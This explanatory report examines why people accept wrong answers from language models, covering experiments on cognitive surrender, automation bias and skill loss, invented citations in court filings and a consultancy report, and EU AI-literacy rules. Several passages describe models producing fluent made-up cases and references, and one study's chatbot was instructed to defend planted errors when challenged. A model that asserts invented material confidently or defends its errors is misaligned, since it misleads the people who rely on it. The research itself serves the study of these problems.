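# Over-reliance on language models and what organisational training can do about it

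## Why do people accept wrong answers from a language model?

A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text that writes answers to requests, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and psychologists offer several explanations for it. People mistake fluent wording for knowledge, and they defer to machines in general. The wrong answer may also match what the user already thinks, or the user may misjudge how well the work is going or have no time to check. These causes overlap, and most experiments trigger several at once, usually by planting errors in a model's answers and counting how many the participants accept. A simpler explanation is that people skip the check because it takes more effort than they expect it to be worth.

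### The "cognitive surrender" experiments

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran the most detailed of the planted-error studies, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials across three experiments. Their puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right one that takes some work. (In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.) A chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o was available beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short rationale in both cases. Participants could question it as much as they liked or ignore it, and they typed in the final answer themselves.

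In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the assistant and 238 had it available. Those who had it opened it on just over half of the puzzles. They followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong, so they noticed some of the errors but accepted most of them. People with the assistant also rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, against 65 for people without it, although about half of its answers were wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

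Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a model's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where a person hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, and keeps reasoning about the rest.

Their third experiment tested whether payment and immediate feedback could reverse the effect. Of 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious of all advice. The table shows the share of puzzles that participants answered correctly. Its last two columns include puzzles on which people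 never opened the assistant.

| Experiment | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, without payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback helped everybody, including people working alone, but did not reduce the damage from a wrong answer. Participants who received both still did almost 19 points worse with a faulty assistant than with none, compared with about 12 points worse in the control group. This comparison is rough because each person faced only one puzzle without the assistant. The study also combined payment with feedback, so their effects can't be separated. This matters for employers because an office can raise the stakes of an error fairly easily, but it can seldom tell people within seconds whether the answer they accepted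 was right.

The second experiment tested time pressure by giving some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle they faced without the assistant, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the assistant at least twice, accuracy on the puzzles where it was wrong fell from 20.4% to 12.1%. Yet hurried participants followed wrong advice about as often as the others did (72.3% against 74.6%). They were less likely to reject the wrong answer and find the right one, which happened in only 6.2% of the cases in which they had consulted a faulty assistant, about 12 points fewer than without the time limit. The share of cases in which they rejected the wrong answer but still got the puzzle wrong rose to 13.8%. The study's statistical model links time pressure to more surrender to the assistant, but the result is only just significant (p = 0.044). These figures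 suggest that time pressure does much of its harm by leaving people no time to work out an alternative, a problem that advice to be sceptical will not solve.

### Fluent and confident wording

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) summarises experiments with 301 participants in which Steyvers and colleagues varied the style of a model's explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

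When people speak fluently and confidently, it is a rough but usable sign that they know the subject, partly because someone who bluffs can lose face or a job. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that training breaks this link for language models. Developers tune models towards the answers readers prefer, and readers prefer fluent, confident ones, so the output sounds that way whether or not it is true. Readers still judge answers by their tone, although tone has lost most of its value as a sign of knowledge.

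Fluent answers may also make people less careful. People normally slow down when a question feels hard, and *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) concludes that instant, polished answers weaken this feeling of difficulty, especially for novices. Users can also become more confident when the model sounds confident. In a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues, reported by Koch, participants' confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence that an AI system expressed, and stayed high after the system was gone. Feedback reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Explanations from the model do not reliably solve the problem. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that they can raise trust and be associated with poorer detection of errors.

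### Automation bias and complacency

Much of the explanation predates language models. Decades ago, aviation researchers described automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking and judging for oneself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake that result from it. People follow wrong advice (an error of commission), or they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). A related problem is complacency, a gradual decline in scrutiny as trust builds.

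An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how strong automation bias can be among professionals. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The product was a simulation, and no language model was involved. The review calls it a plausible concern that fluent text makes automation bias worse, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

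A gap in a long, well-organised answer is hard to see. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or an office retreat, and offered them a ChatGPT plan with one key step deleted. The screen warned that such systems can make mistakes, and the most complete plan for each event won $10. Participants who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss the deleted step. A second study with 300 people assigned the advice at random, and seeing it raised participants' confidence in both the system and themselves. An employee who checks every sentence of an answer for accuracy will not find a step that was left out.

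Complacency at work is harder to measure. Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Koch reports that workers who trusted the tool more described less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability described more. These findings rely on workers' accounts of their own effort. It is also unclear whether trust reduces critical thinking, since people may trust the tool most on tasks where it is reliable.

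### Agreement with what the user already believes

Readers check a message against what they already believe, so they should be more likely to accept an error that fits their beliefs. The evidence for this with language models is thin. Shaw and Nave deliberately planted wrong answers that people find intuitive. Some participants who "followed" the assistant had probably reached the same wrong answer without its help, since people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The follow rate of 79.8% therefore overstates how much the assistant persuaded people. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of harm, and it is still large. But the experiments had no condition with a counterintuitive wrong answer, so they cannot show how much fitting people's intuitions contributed to the errors being accepted.

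Disagreeing with a language model seems to be uncomfortable, which may lead some people to accept its wrong answers. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports an experiment with 440 people in which advice that contradicted participants' judgements was associated with lower confidence. The drop was larger among those who rejected the advice.

People can over-rely on a language model even when its answer doesn't confirm what they already believe. They also accept wrong answers on subjects they have hardly any prior opinion about, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle.

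### Misjudging one's own performance

The turtle example comes from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), the paper behind news reports in July 2026 that AI advice makes people more confident and less accurate. Across five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the model they used, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. This was necessary because following a model is usually sensible, and only advice that is nearly always wrong separates deference from reasonable delegation.

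In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the model declined 3%. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 when AI was available, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. The OECD's *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* repeats the headline figures, a fall in willingness to admit ignorance from 44% to 3% and in accuracy from 27% to 9%. These figures are sound, but the two pairs come from different experiments, and the accuracy figures are averages over the conditions without payment. If people had used the model only for questions they could not answer themselves, the share of correct answers would not have fallen. Some of them must have given up a correct answer they had, or could have reached, for the model's wrong one.

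Financial stakes also helped slightly. In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one. In the first, they asked the model slightly less often than participants without stakes (4.93 times out of six, against 5.44) and got 17% of answers right rather than 10%, but they were no more likely to say "I don't know". When participants were reminded of the stakes before every question, the share of "I don't know" answers among those with AI rose from 2% to 8%, still far below the 41% among those who faced the same stakes without AI. When the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines and office programs, participants without stakes said "I don't know" 1% of the time.

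People can misjudge their own work even when the model helps them. Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 people an AI system and 20 logical reasoning problems from the US Law School Admission Test. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, participants scored three points above a comparison population but overestimated their own scores by four points. A second study with 452 people gave the same results. Participants overestimated themselves even though they could earn extra for judging their performance accurately. Most sent the model a single prompt per question. Without AI, weak performers on such tests overestimate themselves more than strong ones do (the Dunning–Kruger effect). That difference disappeared when participants used AI, and people of all abilities overestimated themselves.

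Participants with higher AI literacy (the knowledge and skill to use AI systems in an informed way and to recognise their risks) were also less accurate in judging themselves. This widely reported result does not show that teaching people about AI backfires, because nobody in the study received any teaching. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes the overconfident group as users who "considered themselves more AI literate". People who rate their own literacy generously may well rate their own test scores generously too, and that alone could produce the correlation. A further reason for caution is that *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that students' ratings of their own skills predicted neither how they handled a model nor how well they did the task.

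The finding bears on how an organisation should judge its training. A survey in which staff report feeling competent with AI is not evidence that they check its output, and on these figures it might be evidence that they don't. The finding also casts doubt on training that only explains how the technology works. Robin Welsch, a co-author, suggests that AI literacy "might be very technical" and so of little help in practice. The results of a small experiment, *From Use to Oversight* (2026), are consistent with this. People who had learned how a writing assistant was built accepted more of its erroneous suggestions than people who had learned what it did. Practice with errors may work better. *Check the box!* cites earlier research in which users who had encountered a system's mistakes during training verified more afterwards.

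People who misjudge their own competence can also rely on AI too little. In a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, which Koch cites, those who overrated their competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken.

### What over-reliance looks like on the screen

All of these experiments score the final answer. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined what people do before they reach it. Its 77 participants, mostly young and recruited from two universities, worked with a GPT-4 chatbot on three 15-minute tasks: ranking items for survival on the moon or in the desert, summarising a 700-word scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted eleven errors in the article summary, twenty in the travel advice and a wrong order in the survival ranking, and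 instructed the chatbot to defend the errors if challenged. A browser extension logged every click, scroll, pause and paste. Software then grouped similar stretches of behaviour and compared them with the number of errors each person had accepted.

People who let few errors through read the task before turning to the chatbot. They pasted less and edited what they pasted. In the ranking task, they read the chatbot's answer once and then finished the ranking on their own. People who over-relied heavily on the chatbot copied and pasted five or six times a minute in the travel task, often taking whole paragraphs. In the ranking task, they switched back to the chatbot for every item, three or four times in ten seconds. In the article task, they scrolled quickly to an obvious spot on the page and made one long paste.

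In the fifth pattern, nine participants in the ranking task paused for a long time, evidently in doubt, and then asked the chatbot follow-up questions such as "Why are salt tablets useful?" and "But there is no air on the moon?" The chatbot produced a justification, and they accepted its answer. "It convinced me," one of them wrote. These participants had noticed the problem, which is what training usually tries to achieve, but they checked the model's answer by asking the same model, and verification requires a source that does not depend on it.

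It is uncertain how well the patterns would serve as warning signs at work. They are correlations from small groups, and Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictor. The time limit may have made careful people work hastily. Wrong answers are also harder to reject when a chatbot has been instructed to defend them than when a model sometimes corrects itself if challenged.

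### When checking pays

So far, not checking has looked like a failing. It can also be a calculation. Checking an output pays when

error probability × chance of catching the error × loss from the error > cost of checking.

Suppose a model is wrong 2% of the time, and a check costs $10 in staff time and catches 80% of errors. If an uncaught error costs $5,000, each check saves 0.02 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $80 on average, so it is well worth making. If an error costs $200, each check saves only $3.20 on average, less than it costs. Checking breaks even when an error costs $625.

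The cost of a check matters as much as the size of the loss. Looking up whether a court case exists may take a minute. If that check costs one dollar, the break-even loss drops to $62.50. *Trusting the Tool* cites supporting research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when verifying the answer was easy compared with solving the task from scratch.

People do not know a model's true error rate, so they rely on a guess when deciding whether to check an answer. Suppose an error would cost $2,000 and a check catches 80% of errors. At the true error rate of 2%, a check is worth $32. A user whom fluent wording has persuaded that the rate is only 0.5% will value the check at $8, and will wrongly skip it if it costs more than $8 but less than $32.

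A second problem is that the employee who checks an answer finishes fewer tasks or works later, while most of the loss from an error falls on the employer or a client. This would remain true even if everybody knew the true error rate. In the earlier example of the $5,000 error, a check is worth $80 to the organisation as a whole. If the employee expects to feel 5% of the loss, through a reprimand or some embarrassment, the check is worth $4 to them and costs them $10. They would have to feel at least one eighth of the loss for checking to be worthwhile to them. A manager who counts documents per day and never traces an error to the person who passed it is, in effect, telling staff not to check. A lesson on hallucinations (plausible statements that a model has made up) may correct the employee's guess about the error rate, but it doesn't change who spends time checking or who bears the loss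 from an error.

The payments in the experiments change this term by shifting a small part of the loss to the person deciding. Even ten or twenty cents had an effect, which suggests that people can check better than they usually do. Marcoccia and colleagues cite an older finding that holding people accountable for accuracy reduces their over-reliance on automated aids.

### Rare errors and falling vigilance

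As models improve, the first term in the formula shrinks. At an error rate of 0.2%, the break-even loss rises from $625 to $6,250, so a sensible person checks fewer outputs. Dell'Acqua modelled this formally in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. In the model, better AI weakens people's incentive to stay attentive, sometimes so much that the person and the AI together do worse than they would with a poorer system. A field experiment then tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who reviewed 44 résumés with algorithmic recommendations of varying quality. According to the abstract at the Innovation Growth Lab, recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI, who spent more time and effort on them.

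Even people who try to check a model's answers may miss errors because their attention fails. People get worse at spotting a signal the rarer it is and the longer they watch for it, a well-documented effect that *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises. This lowers the chance that a check catches anything. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) recounts the classic statement of the problem, Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which observed that automation leaves people with passive monitoring, a job they do poorly. It also describes experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which operators with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than operators with no aid.

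When a model improves and people stop checking its output, total harm can rise or fall depending on the size of the improvement. If 2% of outputs contain errors and reviewers catch 80% of them, four outputs in a thousand go out wrong. If the error rate falls to 1% and people stop checking, ten in a thousand go out wrong. At an error rate of 0.2%, two do. A modest improvement that leads reviewers to stop checking is therefore worse than no improvement, while a large one can be safer even without checks, at least where all errors are about equally harmful.

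Evidence from other fields makes it reasonable to expect that people become less vigilant when errors are rare, but there is no direct evidence of this for language models. Dell'Acqua's recruiters used a prediction tool, not a language model. Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong about half the time, the answers in Marcoccia and colleagues' film study were nearly always wrong, and neither study varied the error rate to see how it affects detection. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct, as it is in most current use. When they tried the film questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of them failed the hardest question but were often right on the others.

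### The case for deferring

Some researchers would not call deference a fault. If a model is right more often than its user, accepting its answers as a rule works better than trusting oneself, even though it will occasionally be wrong. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their data support this, although the word "surrender" suggests otherwise. In the first experiment, accuracy averaged over right and wrong advice was about 51% with the assistant and 46% without it, even though the assistant was wrong half the time. If people had behaved the same way with a less accurate assistant, one that was right on little more than a third of the puzzles would have left them no worse off. Participants in the film experiments could likewise say that they had encountered many accurate chatbots and could not have known that this one was rigged.

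This is a strong argument about averages, and it rules out requiring staff to check everything. It is weaker on two points. Some errors do more harm than others, so a sensible policy would let staff accept the model's answer for an email but have them check it for a contract. The experiments also give only modest signs that people sort their tasks this way unprompted. Participants who stood to lose money still asked the model about most of the questions.

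Deferring to a language model doesn't always save effort, which is its supposed benefit. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found no evidence that using AI saved people time or effort on a set of easy tasks, such as adding 27 and 56. People predicted that they would use AI on 20% of the tasks, but they used it on 38%.

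## What harm does over-reliance do, and how much of it is documented?

The experiments above count wrong answers that people accepted. Harm comes later, when somebody acts on the answer, and records of that are patchy. They are best in law, because a cited case either exists or doesn't, anyone can look it up, and a judge who finds a fake often writes about it. Over-reliance may also do slower damage by leaving people less able to do the work themselves. (Toxic outputs, such as slurs and threats, can hurt people who don't believe a word of them, so they come up later, with the reporting of such outputs.)

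### Invented cases in court

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. Two lawyers suing an airline did their research with ChatGPT and filed a document citing at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. They had relied on the model to confirm its own output, as had the participants who asked a chatbot to justify its own ranking.

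This account comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, started in April 2025. It covers cases from any country in which a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI in more than a passing remark and finds or implies that someone relied on made-up material. An opponent's accusation alone is not enough, although Charlotin includes some decisions that discuss an allegation of AI use without confirming it. The database excludes fake citations that no court wrote about.

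The number of cases on Charlotin's page has grown quickly. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 around the end of May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported 712 by late December, and courts had issued about 90% of those decisions that year. The page listed 1,352 cases in April 2026. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 on the page as of 10 October, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 on 23 November.

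New cases now seem to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and says of the total, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

The fall is probably smaller than it looks. The fourth-quarter figure covers 54 of 92 days, and at that pace the quarter would end at about 200. Charlotin also keeps adding older decisions. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, the 2026 cases add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years. The database held only 712 cases at the end of December, so he must have added about 230 of the older ones since then. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

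Not every entry in the database records a punishment, and penalties are a poor measure of the harm. Vaquill AI downloaded the database on 12 October and counted 587 US entries involving lawyers. Of these, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 a monetary penalty, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of just over $110,000. The database doesn't record the harm to other people. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) cites a New York judge, Linda Kevins, who warned that such filings waste the time and money of the court and the opposing party, and can damage the reputation of judges whose names appear on bogus opinions. The litigants whose cases contain these filings may lose a lot or nothing. In one early entry, a court in Maine dismissed the complaint of a person without a lawyer and ordered legal fees, but Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still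 win because they were right on the merits.

### Who files them

Most of the people in the database have no lawyer. They account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries in Vaquill AI's count, or 59%. In a British collection by the barrister Matthew Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), 64 of 100 entries involve people without a lawyer, 18 involve lawyers, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases, and warns that the figures don't show which group makes more errors. No employer trains people who represent themselves, so even perfect training in every law firm would not have prevented most of these cases.

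*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Pfefferkorn at Stanford, gives the most detailed breakdown of the lawyers involved. It covers the 114 US cases involving lawyers or paralegals that were in Charlotin's database in October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were lawyers practising alone and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Firms with more than 25 lawyers appeared only eleven times. Two of those had more than 1,000 lawyers (K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan), and the elite New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell has since had a case too. The faulty filing came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of the cases and from the defendant's in 31%.

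These numbers can't show that large firms train their staff better. Pfefferkorn describes the US legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so such practices would fill much of the list even if every lawyer were equally careless. Small firms also have less money for research tools. The lawyers in *Mata* said they had turned to ChatGPT partly because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases.

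Large firms can also afford to employ people to check citations before a document goes out. Suppose lawyers in large and small firms let invented cases into their drafts equally often, but the large firms' checkers catch nine in ten. Courts would then see ten times as many invented cases per draft from small firms, even though training had made no difference.

The chance of getting caught may also differ, because a small plaintiff's firm that sues a company will often face a well-funded opponent, who is more likely to look up every citation. To isolate the effect of training, a study would have to compare trained and untrained lawyers with similar tools, opponents and checks on their work.

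The data on tools have the same weakness. Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases include the tool's name. Of these, 18 involved ChatGPT, six involved products from the legal publisher Westlaw and five involved Anthropic's Claude. A year later, Vaquill AI found a named tool in 117 of its 587 entries, and about half of those again involved ChatGPT or another GPT model. ChatGPT may appear most often only because more lawyers use it. Roughly 30 to 40 entries list a product sold specifically to lawyers, so banning only ChatGPT for research would still leave a firm exposed.

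### A consultancy's report and the scientific literature

In 2025 Deloitte Australia wrote a report for the country's employment department on the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system for penalising welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Its errors included three academic references that do not exist and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment, according to Tadros and Karp (2025) in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*. A researcher spotted the errors, according to Paoli (2025) in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (the price is in US dollars). They had therefore got past whatever review Deloitte and the department gave the report.

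Deloitte admitted that it had used AI. A corrected version appeared on the department's website in early October, three months after the date on the original, with more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes removed. In a letter of 14 October, Deloitte (2025) apologised to the head of the department. CFO Dive reported that it refunded just over A$97,000, or about 22% of the contract. The refund is part of what the errors cost Deloitte. Any harm to welfare recipients would depend on whether the errors changed something the department did, which is much harder to trace than the errors themselves.

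Court cases and newspaper scandals cover only the errors that somebody noticed. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) instead audits 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, and conservatively estimates that 146,932 references produced in 2025 alone were hallucinated. These were spread thinly over many papers, and were more common in fields that took up AI quickly and among small and early-career teams. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

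The audit is a better guide to the scale of the problem than any list of scandals, because it did not depend on readers complaining. Science and law differ, so nobody can use it to work out how many fake citations courts miss, but it does show that expert readers can miss a very large number. A false reference at the end of a paper may mislead nobody, so the audit too measures errors rather than harm.

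### Loss of skill

A person who hands work to a model gets less practice at it. This matters for over-reliance because checking the model's work takes skill. An employee who can no longer do the task is less likely to catch an error, which lowers the value of each check in the earlier formula.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiments on this, three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, 354 people solved fraction problems. One group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve problems. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so people could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had lost the assistant solved 57% of these, compared with 73% in the group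 that had worked alone throughout. They also skipped 20%, compared with 11%.

The 16-point gap is probably an overestimate. Liu, Christian and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still pass that test by copying from GPT-5. The control group shrank from 163 to 122 people, and the AI group only from 191 to 185, so the AI group may have kept more weak performers. The researchers point this out, and they fixed it in the second experiment by testing everybody before the assistant appeared.

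The second experiment is therefore the one to rely on. It had 667 participants, of whom 585 remained in the analysis, and its gap was much smaller:

| | Had the assistant, then lost it | Worked alone throughout |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, solved | 57% | 73% |
| First experiment, skipped | 20% | 11% |
| Second experiment, solved | 71% | 77% |
| Second experiment, skipped | 10% | 7% |

The six-point gap in problems solved is statistically significant (p = 0.020), though small (0.19 standard deviations). The difference in skipping is not significant. The third experiment, with 201 people, tested reading comprehension instead, and the researchers report the same pattern.

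How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and those who had never opened it solved 89%. The groups had done about equally well on the initial test. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who didn't use it may have been more motivated.

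It is less clear that anybody lost a skill. The control group had just practised on eleven problems without help, while many in the AI group had practised on none, so part of the gap may be learning that never took place. But people who had asked the AI for answers scored ten points lower than on their own initial test, while the control group's scores hardly changed. Frustration at losing the assistant could explain some of that drop, especially as pay did not depend on right answers. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the final problems followed immediately, so the experiments don't show whether the effect would last until the next day. Liu, Christian and colleagues worry that it could build up over months of use, but they did not test this.

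A longer MIT study, described in MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, had 67 participants judge over four weeks whether pairs of headlines and images were real. With a chatbot's help, they were 21% more accurate. By the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without the chatbot was 15 percentage points lower than before the study. About a quarter felt they were improving even as their performance declined.

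This is a large drop, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence from the fraction problems. The sample is small, the study used only about 50 news items, and the 15 points come from comparing people with their own earlier scores, so boredom or harder items in the fourth week could explain part of the drop. In the same study, guiding questions from the chatbot were associated with better unaided judgement later, which fits the results for people who asked for hints.

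Evidence from workplaces is scarcer. MIT News mentions a 2025 study in which doctors who used AI became worse at detecting cancer on their own. But Liu, Christian and colleagues describe the earlier research on AI and loss of skill as largely correlational or limited to small samples. Together, the studies make it likely that copying answers leaves people somewhat worse at a task straight afterwards. They don't show that employees lose professional skills for good, or that clients suffer as a result.

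### The missing denominator

To know whether language models are becoming safer to rely on, one needs the number of errors per use. The court database supplies only part of that:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × chance that a filing contains invented material × chance that a court notices and writes about it.

Training is supposed to lower the risk of an error in each AI-assisted filing, but the database shows only the product of that risk, the number of such filings, and the chance that a court notices an error. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, recorded cases fell by 19%. If nothing else changed, the risk per filing also fell by 19%. If the number of AI-assisted filings grew by half, the risk per filing fell by 46%. If the number of filings stayed level but courts became a third less likely to notice an error, the risk per filing rose by 22%.

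Courts might well notice fewer AI mistakes as models improve. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes legal mistakes ranging from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. Fake cases are the easiest of these to catch. A better model that cites real cases for claims they don't quite support will cause fewer scandals, but won't necessarily produce better filings. The steep rise in reported fakes in 2025 is also hard to interpret, because more lawyers were using AI, but judges had also learned to look for fakes and Charlotin had begun to collect them.

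Estimates of AI use have only recently appeared, and they vary widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, in four US state courts. In Santa Clara County, California, the share with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. The researchers calibrated their method on filings from Charlotin's database, where AI had almost certainly been used. Calibration was important because one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

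Cedar News' *More people use AI in court filings, new research from Stanford shows* (2026) reports that AI use among people without lawyers rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026 in the same county. *The New Pro Se* (2026) found a net increase of only 9.8% in federal court complaints from such people that read like AI writing, but it aimed to flag the most plausible cases of AI use, not to count every user. These estimates are so far apart that the calculated risk per filing depends on which study is used. Complaints are also not ideal to count, because they mostly set out facts, while invented cases tend to appear in the legal arguments that come later.

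The number of incidents per lawsuit is also a poor measure of the risk to a lawyer who uses a model, because many lawsuits involve no AI. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) suggests that the 719 cases then in the database may be a very small share of US litigation, which is a fair point about the burden on courts. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) passes on a proposal by Oliver Roberts that US courts should have to report every AI-related sanction to a central office. This would improve the count of incidents, but the number of uses would remain just as uncertain.

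Surveys that ask workers whether they check AI output can't show how much harm over-reliance does, because they don't measure how many of the unchecked answers were wrong. The results also depend on the wording. Asking whether someone has ever passed on an unchecked answer will produce a much higher figure than asking whether they usually do.

An employer is better placed than a court to measure how often errors occur, because it can log how often staff use a model and check a random sample of what they send out. But serious errors are rare, so detecting a change takes a large sample. Suppose 1% of AI-assisted documents contain a serious error when they go out, and training halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual standard of statistical significance, the employer would have to check about 4,700 documents from trained staff and as many from untrained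 staff. Few organisations will do that, and a firm that only counts the errors that come to light before and after a course will have far too few to tell whether the course worked.

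## What must an organisation teach its staff, and how can it do so?

Employers in the European Union must take steps to educate their staff about AI, even though few can measure whether training prevents errors. The duty comes from Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers organisations that supply AI systems (providers) and those that use them in their work (deployers), whatever their size or sector. According to *AI literacy*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the duty applies to general chatbots as well as specialised systems, and extends to contractors who use AI on the organisation's behalf. The Act also applies to organisations outside the EU if people use the AI system's output inside it.

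Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the legal definition of AI literacy, which is the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people "to make an informed deployment of AI systems" and to be aware of the opportunities, risks and possible harm. The duty therefore concerns what people know. An organisation can fulfil it without showing that its staff check anything or that fewer errors reach its clients.

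### How the EU softened its rule

The first version of Article 4 required organisations to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. It gave little detail about what would count as compliance, as lawyers pointed out in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025).

The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*, first published in May 2025, advises that merely asking staff to read a system's instructions "might be ineffective and insufficient". Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes Q&A on AI literacy* explains that staff who write or translate with a tool such as ChatGPT should learn about its specific risks, including hallucination. Employees whose job is to review AI output are not exempt, and if anything need more AI literacy than their colleagues.

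In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to drop the AI literacy obligation on organisations. The Commission and the member states would encourage AI literacy instead. The European Parliament and the member states' governments kept a weaker obligation in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which has been in force since 27 July 2026. Organisations must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", taking account of what their staff already know, the context in which they will use the systems and the people affected. They do not have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

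The legislators explain in the regulation's preamble that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and created extra compliance work, particularly for smaller firms. They also write that AI literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal obligations and penalties.

That last point is optimistic. An employer has good reason to prevent errors that harm it, but much of the damage from invented court cases fell on opponents and judges. Where other people bear the loss, an employer that follows its own interests will train its staff too little. The old wording also specified a result, though vaguely, whereas an organisation can now arguably comply by running a course even if its staff learn nothing.

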